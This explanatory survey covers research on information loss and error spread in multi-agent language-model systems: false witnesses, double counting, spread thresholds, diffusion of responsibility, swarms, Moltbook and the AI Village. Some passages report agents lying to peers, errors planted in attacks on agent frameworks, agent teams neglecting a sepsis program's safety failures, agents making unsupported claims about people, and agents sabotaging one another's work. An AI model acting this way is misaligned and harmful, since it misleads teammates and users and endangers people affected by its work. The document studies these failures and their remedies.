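To test whether the liar had to keep arguing to mislead the others, Yan and colleagues removed it before the discussion in runs with GPT-5.5. When it left without giving any evidence, the remaining four agents found the right place in 93 of 120 runs. When it gave its false report and then left, they did so in only 37, compared with 31 when it stayed. The false report therefore did far more harm than a missing one, and honest agents kept repeating it after the liar had gone.

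When three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion, the group reached a majority for the false location 90% less often, but it also reached one for the true location less often. This caution may suit a team that can postpone its decision. The agents used little or no reasoning in these tests, so the results may underestimate what the same models can do.

### How far have stronger models closed the gap?

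Mythos 5's 85% is a large improvement on other models' hidden-profile results, but one model's lead doesn't establish a steady trend. Results on HiddenBench suggest that a model can solve problems well by itself and still do poorly in a team. Versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and one with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in a team than when it had all the facts. Yet two copies of GPT-5 did very well on the collaboration-tax puzzles. Among the many differences between the two settings, agents in the puzzles knew that their partner had the other half, while agents in HiddenBench weren't told that others had facts they lacked.

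*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) provides a harder test, with decisions based on real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, the researchers identified a minimal set of facts needed for the answer. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in source documents.

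GPT-5.5 lost much less than average when the facts were divided among agents. It lost about nine points on average over ten collections of legal, financial and medical problems, and seven points or less on seven of them. Its largest loss was 31 points, on a collection of long medical records. Each collection had only 11 to 45 problems, so the figures for individual collections are imprecise.

Finding the facts remained difficult, though not always because the agents worked as a team. On checks of financial statements, a GPT-5.5 team searching the documents succeeded in 63.3% of cases, compared with 36.7% for a single agent with all the documents. On tax calculations, the single agent did better, with 40.0% to the team's 22.2%. The benefit of dividing the reading can therefore outweigh the drawbacks of having to communicate, though not on every task.

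The main comparison in TeamGym used a coordinator that chose who spoke and made the final decision. On 59 financial problems, two Qwen models did better when the agents spoke in turn and a separate agent read the discussion and decided. Success was 17.8 points higher than with the coordinator, and 31.4 points higher when one agent had all but one of the necessary facts. The coordinator tended to ask that agent a narrow question, and the agent answered only that. When agents spoke in turn, they could mention facts that nobody knew to ask for.

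Open discussion can also make a group's decisions worse, because agents with nothing useful to add still speak. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents documents that contained none of the necessary facts. Removing those agents' messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%, with the messages from the agents that had the facts unchanged.

A model that combines honest reports well can still handle a false one badly. Of the three models that Yan and colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 found the object most often when all the witnesses were honest. When one witness lied, its success rate fell by 79 percentage points, to the lowest of the three.

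## Why might decentralised systems lack safeguards against degraded information?

Agents in any structure can lose or distort a fact when they pass it on, so reliability also depends on how the system corrects these errors. Some agent has to notice the error, find out what the source established and send the correction to everyone who needs it. The designer of a fixed workflow can assign this work to a stage in advance, and an orchestrator can assign it during the job. In a peer team or an agent community, each agent may see only some of the messages, and none is responsible for comparing reports. A false claim that several agents repeat can look well supported, and a correction may reach only some of them. On this argument, decentralised systems preserve information less well even when their agents are just as careful, because they lack safeguards that a designed structure provides.

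The argument depends on the assumptions that designed structures have these safeguards and that decentralised ones can't. The first is often false. For example, Bu and colleagues tested strict workflows that had been designed in advance, yet the later stages had no access to the original problem. The second assumption has to be examined for each safeguard.

### Removed or only unassigned?

| Safeguard | What a designer or orchestrator can arrange | What decentralisation changes |
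|---|---|---|
| Access to the original | Give the accounts note to every agent that edits billing code | Nothing, if the agents share the company's files; an outside agent in a community may have no access |
| An appointed checker | Send every change to a reviewer | Nobody has the job until the peers choose someone |
| One current version | Keep a single plan and replace old dates in it | Copies can disagree until every message arrives |
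| Known sources | Require a source for each claim | Peers can follow the same rule, but an open community may be unable to enforce it |
| Someone responsible | Name the agent that must act on a restriction | Nobody has the job until the peers choose someone |
| A rule for stopping | End the work after the last stage or when the orchestrator decides | A team can set a limit on rounds; a community usually has no end |

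Of these safeguards, only keeping a single current version becomes harder simply because no agent is in charge. A peer team can use the others, though it may never set them up. Which agents can message each other is a separate setting from which has authority, so a team can let everyone write to everyone and still give one peer the final say over the billing table. Such a team is arguably no longer fully decentralised, but it avoids most of the overhead of an orchestrator because that peer doesn't divide up the task or read every report.

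Access to the original may be the most valuable item in the table. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's stored memory and then asked it questions. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. The test involved one agent rather than a team, but an agent that relies on a peer's note is in a similar position.

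### One source that looks like five

Suppose one web-shop agent misreads the accounts note and reports that the freeze on the billing table is over. Four others repeat this in their own messages. A sixth agent, about to edit the table, now has five messages that agree.

Say that such a report is right 70% of the time, and that the sixth agent at first considers both answers equally likely. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. Five of them give

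odds = (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

which is a probability of 98.6%. But only one agent read the note, so the right figure is 70%. The sixth agent thinks it has a 1.4% chance of being wrong when the chance is really 30%. This mistake is called double counting, although here the agent counts the same evidence five times.

Reading more carefully may not help an agent tell a copied report from an independent one. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of two identical reports, each 70% reliable. The right probability is still 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, but 84.5% if it comes from a separate observation. A rule based only on the text gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

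Bara also tested this with a small Claude model that read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. A program combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one report, it did so 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, which the program treated as independent, the figure fell to 26.3%. In another test with 16 reports, the problem disappeared when each report came from a different memo.

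Counting every source exactly once would be too strict, because a second reader may catch something the first misread. If the errors of any two reports have correlation r, then under Bara's assumptions k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0 that is k, and with r = 1 it is always one. Reports on the same memo shared the memo's own errors, and the model also tended to misread it in the same way each time. Bara's estimates of these two effects put r at about 0.81, so five reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

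Language models often treat copies of a claim as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted. Two conditions included a note that all three reports came from one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three wordings | Three wordings, with note |
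|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Agents usually pass on a claim in their own words, so the last two columns best reflect what happens in a team. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every exact copy but still accepted over a third of the reworded reports.

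These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones can do much better when told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models six reports from two sources, along with the exact probabilities of error. In one condition, errors were independent even between reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then gave almost exactly the right probabilities without further guidance. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse because they discarded useful evidence. The same instruction improved GPT-6 Luna's answers. It made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports' errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies.

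In a peer team, an agent may not know how the reports it receives are related. It can receive its own earlier claim back from a neighbour and mistake it for independent support. Engineers encountered this problem in networks of sensors and people long before language models. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) traces it to members not knowing who communicates with whom.

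An orchestrator has the advantage of knowing which documents it gave to which worker, but it can still send one document to five workers and count their answers as five separate votes. Having a judge isn't enough either. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drew conclusions from a shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper recommends recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A team without a leader could keep such a record too.

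### Why corrections are harder than additions

If accounts moves the end of the freeze from Friday to Monday, the agents have to receive the new date and replace the old one wherever they have used it.

A result about ordinary distributed programs, which run on several machines that exchange messages with unpredictable delays, helps to explain the difficulty. It is called the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if extra input never makes it withdraw an output. For any two sets of input S and T,

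if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

The theorem states that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Coordination" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field. It covers messages that make machines wait or agree, but not messages that only supply data.

For example, two database operations may each be waiting for the other to finish. A machine that detects this deadlock can report it at once, because no later message can show that it isn't there. But even if a machine has found no references to an object, it can't safely delete the object until it has received reports from all the other machines, because any of them may hold a reference.

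The same applies to the billing rule. An agent that finds the accounts note can immediately tell the others that a restriction exists, but to conclude that there is no restriction, an agent must know that it has heard from everyone who might have found one, and it can't infer that from the other peers' silence.

Programmers can make some corrections behave like additions. In an online shop, customers add items to a cart and remove them, and several servers may receive these requests in different orders. If each server keeps one list of additions and another of removals, both lists only grow, and all servers end up with the same cart. Checkout can still go wrong, because a server might process the order before a removal arrives. The customer's browser can prevent this by sending a list of all earlier changes with the order, so that the server can wait until it has them all.

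Web-shop agents could likewise leave the Friday entry in place and add another changing the date to Monday. Any agent with both entries would then find the same date, whichever arrived first. But an agent that edits the table on Friday, like a server at checkout, needs to check whether it has missed a change. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains coordination in terms of commitments, decisions that irrevocably rule out other outcomes. On this view, the agents can share findings freely and need to wait for one another only before a commitment such as the edit.

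Agents can wait for one another without a central agent. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe protocols that let separate machines make decisions jointly. So even where the theorem applies, it justifies using a protocol for certain decisions, but not adding an orchestrator.

The theorem applies to language-model agents only by analogy. Hellerstein notes that the original proof covered programs in one logic-based database language on a particular network model, and that people have since applied the result far more widely than the proof allows. The 2026 paper extends it to a much larger class of systems, but still requires a precise definition of when one output includes another. Meiklejohn applied the idea to agents in April 2026 and noted that nobody had yet done so formally. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a message between agents can gradually change its meaning without an obvious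 error at any step, so two agents with identical records may still act differently. Agents can also be consistent but wrong if their records agree on the wrong date.

*CodeCRDT* (2025) adapts data structures from shared text editors to coding agents. These structures guarantee that all the agents' copies eventually contain the same text without a central agent to merge them, but they can't guarantee that the text is correct.

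A correction also has to reach the conclusions that agents drew from the old fact. An agent may have written "deploy the billing change on Saturday" without mentioning the freeze. In experiments reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting a fact in an agent's memory but leaving an outdated conclusion there lowered the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%. To find such conclusions, a system has to record which facts each one came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no shared-memory system that could trace a withdrawn permission through every copy and everything derived from it. This finding includes systems with central control of the memory, so central control hasn't solved the problem so far.

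### When does an error spread?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with a model like those used for epidemics. It has four ingredients:

- **s(i, t)** is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim in round *t*.
- **A** is a table of links. Its entry a(i, j) is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages, and 0 otherwise.
- **β** is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one other agent that holds it.
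- **δ** is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example after checking a source.

From one round to the next,

s(i, t+1) = (1 − δ) s(i, t) + (1 − s(i, t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β a(i, j) s(j, t))]

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that adopt it now. The product, taken over all other agents *j*, is the probability that none of them passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

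At the start, hardly any agent holds the claim and every s is small. The factor 1 − s(i, t) is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to a simple sum:

s(i, t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s(i, t) + β Σⱼ a(i, j) s(j, t)

The sum's growth rate depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest factor by which the links can multiply the probabilities in every round. Suppose ten agents all read one another and each holds the claim with the same small probability s. Each reads nine others, so the sum is 9s and ρ(A) = 9.

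When nine workers communicate only with a hub, ρ(A) = 3. If each worker's probability is x and the hub's is 3x, the hub reads nine workers whose probabilities sum to 9x, and each worker reads only the hub, whose probability is 3x. In both cases, the sum is three times the agent's own probability.

In each early round, the probabilities grow by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A). This is above 1, and the error spreads, if

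βρ(A) > δ

With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the peer team is at greater risk. Its ten linked agents are above the threshold (0.45 > 0.3), so the error grows by about 15% per round. The hub and its workers are below it (0.15 < 0.3), so the error shrinks by about 15% per round.

But β and δ may themselves depend on the structure. Xie and colleagues estimated both from runs with five agents.

| Structure | ρ(A) | β | δ | Agents reached after five rounds |
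|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| All linked together | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The researchers saw the error spread quickly through the hub and more slowly among the peers. The hub network has fewer links, but each was almost twice as likely to transmit the error as a link between peers, which nearly made up for the smaller number. As a result, βρ(A) is 1.34 with the hub and 1.48 among the peers. Perhaps a worker that receives messages only from its manager is more likely to repeat them than a peer with four messages to choose from, but the experiment didn't test this.

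The chain shows another limit of the formula. A chain has no loops, so ρ(A) is zero and an error can't keep growing, yet the error still reached 92% of the agents. The threshold indicates whether an error will build up over repeated rounds, but a single pass down a chain can be enough to spread it to most of the agents.

The "error" in these runs was also a meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it copied it exactly. The agents had no reason to doubt the codeword or look for a source, which may be why δ came out close to zero. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of deliberate attacks on six real frameworks, β was 0.22 and 0.47 for the two with a hub, and 0.27 and 0.36 for the two with open discussion. β varied more within each type than between the two types. The researchers call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

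Where an error starts can matter more than the number of links. In tests on the two frameworks with a hub, an error planted at the hub reached every agent. When the error started with a worker, the infection rate was 16% in one framework and 10% in the other, so the hub stopped most errors from workers.

Links carry good information as well as bad. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both with six GPT-3.5 agents on multiple-choice questions. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 the team had got wrong. By their measure of one agent's influence, a chain reduced the effect of the planted error by up to 19% compared with a fully linked team, while full linking increased the effect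 of the planted right answer by 10.5%. Teams with a moderate number of links had the highest accuracy. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and stronger agents may be better at telling a good answer from a bad one, which would make extra links less risky. But the result does show that cutting links to stop errors also limits the spread of correct information, which is a particular problem if only one agent has found the accounts note.

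### When everyone could act and nobody does

An agent may notice a problem but leave it alone because the problem falls outside its own part of the job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in people since the 1960s. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. The experiment compared a single agent with a team of eight coders and a manager that divided up the work.

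With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but at most about five with two less capable models. Mythos Preview agents in a team were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem if they discovered it.

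Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It fell to 4 when the analysis adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix. This fits diffusion of responsibility, though a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause.

| Change | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| One coder named as safety lead, plus a safety document from the manager | Brought teams back to the single agent's level |
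| Safety lead alone | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document alone | Modest and inconsistent gains |
| Group chat | Partial gains with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Review by separate reviewers, other coders or the manager | Didn't close the gap, even with instructions to consider safety |
| Every coder told it is responsible for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Coders told to report concerns to the manager | Didn't close the gap |

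The team had a central manager from the start, so the lack of a centre can't have caused its problem. Making the manager responsible for safety concerns didn't help much, and neither did making everyone responsible. The safety lead was an ordinary coder who had to check the complete program and could change any file. A peer team could give one of its members the same role, although in this team the manager appointed the lead.

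The results varied between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Using the lead and the document together was again the most reliable remedy, but Opus 4.7 was the only model for which differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap. Both tasks measured how agents balanced safety against another goal, not how many facts they lost, but they are still relevant to lost facts because an agent that finds the accounts note while working on the website has to decide whether a billing rule is its responsibility.

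### Can peers replace a central checker?

Defenders of decentralised systems can reply that peers can check one another, and that a central agent is a single point of failure. In a peer team, the billing rule can travel by several routes, so it can still get through if one agent leaves it out. The errors that Xie and colleagues planted at the hub illustrate the danger of relying on one agent to relay everything.

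A shared record can provide some of the safeguards that a central agent would. Meiklejohn summarises a 2025 study by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips under many constraints. A notebook that every agent could add findings to reduced errors from invented details by 18%. An orchestrator that guided the conversation reduced errors by a further 13.5% in the areas it targeted. With both, the agents produced acceptable plans in 25% of cases, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. The notebook seems to have helped at least as much as the orchestrator.

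In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with an orchestrator omitted less information, but leaderless teams solved slightly more tasks. Central control also doesn't prevent agents from reinforcing one another's errors, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists among the main risks even when one organisation controls every agent.

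A peer, like any reviewer, helps most when it checks the source instead of rereading the message. If one peer opens the accounts note, it can correct the whole team. Peers that only repeat what they have read can keep a false report circulating, as in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

In the web shop, the peers could agree not to edit the billing table without asking one particular agent, which must read the latest note from accounts before it answers. The rest of the work could go on without a leader. A mistake by that agent would put the billing table at risk, but the agent couldn't misdirect work on the website or the customer database.

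## How do large groups of agents behave in practice?

Experiments with language-model agents usually involve ten or fewer. Researchers study larger groups in three main settings. In a controlled swarm, many agents get the same task, and the researchers can change the model, the prompt or the number of agents to see the effect. In other experiments, each agent serves a different person, and these people may want different things. In an open community, agents with different owners meet on a public platform. This setting is the most realistic, but nobody controls it, and an observer often can't tell which model runs an account or whether a person told the agent what to write.

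A large group's activity is easier to measure than its fidelity, which is how closely a claim still matches its source after agents pass it on. Software can count posts, code changes and repeated phrases, but measuring fidelity requires a record of the source, which only some studies of large groups have.

### Swarms with a shared task

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a search for security flaws in open-source software. A swarm of 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the code assigned to the independent agents, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per finding. Overall, the swarm used about a third as many tokens per finding, but about half of its findings were outside that code.

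The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A separate agent judged whether each of the swarm's findings was valid and new, so the count of its findings reflects more than how much output it produced. However, the agents in this search didn't rely on one another's results, so the search is weak evidence of how well information survives as it passes between agents.

Agents depend on one another much more when they build one program together. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Agents added code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that join the main code once someone merges them.

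Anthropic recorded the share of pull requests that the agents merged, and how much they worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share *w* of a file, other agents wrote 1 − *w*. The agent's code-sharing score averages 1 − *w* over its files, giving more weight to files it wrote more of:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18. One that wrote half of each of its files scores 0.5, and one that worked only on its own files scores zero.

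In runs with 80 agents, the oldest models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share while its agents also worked on one another's code.

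Merging measures activity. Agents that keep to their own files avoid conflicts but may learn little from one another. In the web shop, the invoicing agent might never have a conflict and still not hear about the freeze on the billing table.

Anthropic also compared three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed teams such as programming, artistic direction and play testing, and the third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games that had confusing interfaces and ran at a speed unsuited to human players.

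Cursor, by contrast, found that separating planners from workers helped a lot. One possible reason is that Cursor built the division of work into its system, whereas Anthropic gave its agents the same forum and repository under every prompt and only told them who was in charge. Cursor's projects also had clearer standards, while Anthropic found that its models had poor taste in games.

### When every agent makes the same choice

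Agents that run on the same model and start from similar contexts often act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

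The 30 agents in the game experiment all started at the same time, so most of the 18 probably didn't copy the name from anyone. Agents can therefore agree even when they have no independent evidence and haven't influenced each other. By Bara's formula, their reports together would be worth little more than a single report if their errors were just as similar.

Agents that make identical choices can also overload a shared resource. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 of them.

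Accurate information doesn't prevent this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, A and B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the agents' status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as unavailable.

In one test, nine agents still had jobs to finish in the last round. Server A could process six and server B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

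C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The researchers showed nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents a record of a successful request to A, which proved that A was working again. In each of 24 runs, all nine agents then chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. With seven agents at A and two at B, they would have completed eight.

The record still helped. Without it, only about a quarter of the Haiku agents chose A, and more jobs missed the deadline (30% instead of 19%). But every agent had the same correct fact, so passing it on more faithfully couldn't have helped further. The agents needed a way to make different choices. If each had chosen A at random with probability 7/9 and B otherwise, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

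All five models in the study left capacity unused after agents shared a success. The researchers reduced this waste with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by giving each agent a different number, without saying what to do with it. The agents spread out more across the two servers and completed more jobs, even though they chose each server about as often overall as before.

Similarity is also a problem when a group is supposed to come up with different ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents. It measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. The score is 1 when all the proposals are identical and rises as they become less alike.

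Increasing the group from three agents to seven lowered the score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Groups told to act as early-career researchers without a leader produced the most diverse proposals, with a diversity score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, though a language model rated their proposals slightly higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Groups led by a senior expert also produced proposals that were similar to one another. Seniority alone didn't cause this similarity, because when all agents had equal status, those playing senior researchers produced more diverse proposals than those playing junior ones.

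Having agents write down their ideas before any discussion gave the highest diversity at the start. Dividing them into subgroups helped keep criticism going later. Most of these results come from DeepSeek-V3, and the remedies don't work equally well with every model. With o1-mini, subgroups reduced diversity. The study doesn't measure fidelity, since a new idea has no source to match. On a question with one right answer, a group's answers should become less diverse as it learns more.

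### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a limited token budget, developers trying to merge code before a release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. The table gives results for the first three as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. The agents in these teams could message one another.

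| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In each group order or booking scenario, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

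Here the researchers measured where information got lost. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But in only 47–67% of these runs was the request in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking, because an agent could act before the program had delivered its messages. Teams honoured 56–68% of requests that were in the agent's context and 19–36% of those that weren't. Late delivery therefore explains only part of the problem, since agents often failed to honour requests they had received.

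Agents also made claims about people that the information available to them didn't support. This happened at least once in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those made by its own teams, and the researchers didn't compare its judgements with human ones. They also didn't establish that the unsupported claims made the outcomes worse.

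In the clinic, agents sometimes had the facts but didn't act on them. Some patients revealed the reasons for their urgency over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the booking had them. With Sonnet 5, at least one agent had all the facts in only 47% of these failures, so missing information was a bigger problem.

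More messages didn't necessarily help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't message one another did better than teams that could (81.0% versus 69.5%), though they could still share information through patient notes. With the token budget, however, Opus 5 teams without messages achieved only 7% of the best outcome.

In larger teams that shared a token budget, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Teams of sixteen averaged 1.6 active agents, compared with 2.6 in teams of four. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, although here each agent also had jobs to run for its own user.

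The researchers found remedies for all four settings, but they weren't the same ones.

| Setting | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An extra agent that leads the team and ranks jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Code release | A lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change | 97% with both models |
| Clinic appointments | Instructions to book the same day, use information from other callers and book before the call ends | 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5 |
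| Group orders and bookings | No checkout until the agent has read its messages | Honoured the request in 73% (Opus 5) and 62% (Sonnet 5) of reruns of failed cases |

Letting only a lead place the group order made almost no difference. With Opus 5, 47.4% of the failed cases succeeded when rerun with a lead, compared with 45.5% when rerun without any change. In the code release, Opus 5 agents didn't need a lead once they knew the order of priority.

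The clinic teams did better than the coordinator did without the extra instructions, so separate agents don't necessarily do worse. But the designers had to know what was going wrong to choose a remedy, and someone needed the authority to apply it. When agents belonging to strangers share a resource, there may be nobody with that authority.

Anthropic set up a sharper conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. None knew at first that the others were also following instructions. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents left notes explaining the conflict and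 asked a person to intervene.

### Moltbook and its human influence

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. In posts that attracted worldwide attention, agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility towards humanity.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed more than 2.7 million interactions among 90,704 agents from the first three weeks. Most agents (93.5%) belonged to a large group that did very little. To study how information spread, they searched for sequences of two to five words that appeared in posts by different agents. This shows which phrases became popular, but not whether the claims were true or kept their meaning.

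They also looked for groups of agents solving technical problems together. Out of 60,045 technical threads, 164 met their criteria for collaboration, and 6.7% of those counted as successful. Comparable threads with a single agent scored higher by an average of 0.88 standard deviations, which is a large difference.

This result doesn't establish that collaboration made the agents' work worse. Yee and Koh note that the collaborative threads probably dealt with harder problems. Their quality score also depended heavily on code. It gave 30% for including code, 20% for tests, 20% for valid syntax and 30% for the quality of the comments. A thread needed at least 50% to count as a success, but one that solved a problem perfectly without code could get at most 30%.

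Another difficulty is that people influenced much of what the agents wrote. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how much by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw, the program behind these agents, wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation:

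coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation. If the gaps average four hours and have a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient is 0.25. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

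A 44-hour shutdown tested the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than among agents in general. This supports a link between irregular timing and an attentive owner, but it can't show who wrote a particular post. Timing was also not significantly associated with other possible signs of human influence, such as promotional language.

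Regular posting doesn't make an agent independent of people either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that shape what their agents discuss and how they communicate. But these files don't determine everything. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they drifted from their stated personalities towards the habits of the communities they posted in. They also objected when others broke those habits, so the agents did correct one another, at least on conduct.

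Li also measured how quickly features of an opening post faded as agents replied to it and to one another. The half-life was 0.58 levels of reply in threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 in those started by autonomous ones. If the decay were steady, about 30% and 38% of a feature would remain after one reply. This measures information loss more directly than counting posts does, but a feature can also fade because a reply takes up a new point without misreporting the old one. Conversations were also short, with 93.8% of comments replying directly to the original post.

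### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much smaller community, and observers can follow a claim from one agent to the next. It has 27 agents, which work for eight hours a day towards goals such as raising money for charity. They have their own computers and share a group chat, email and documents. Kozobarich followed the agents as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so its cases show how information can go wrong but not how often it does.

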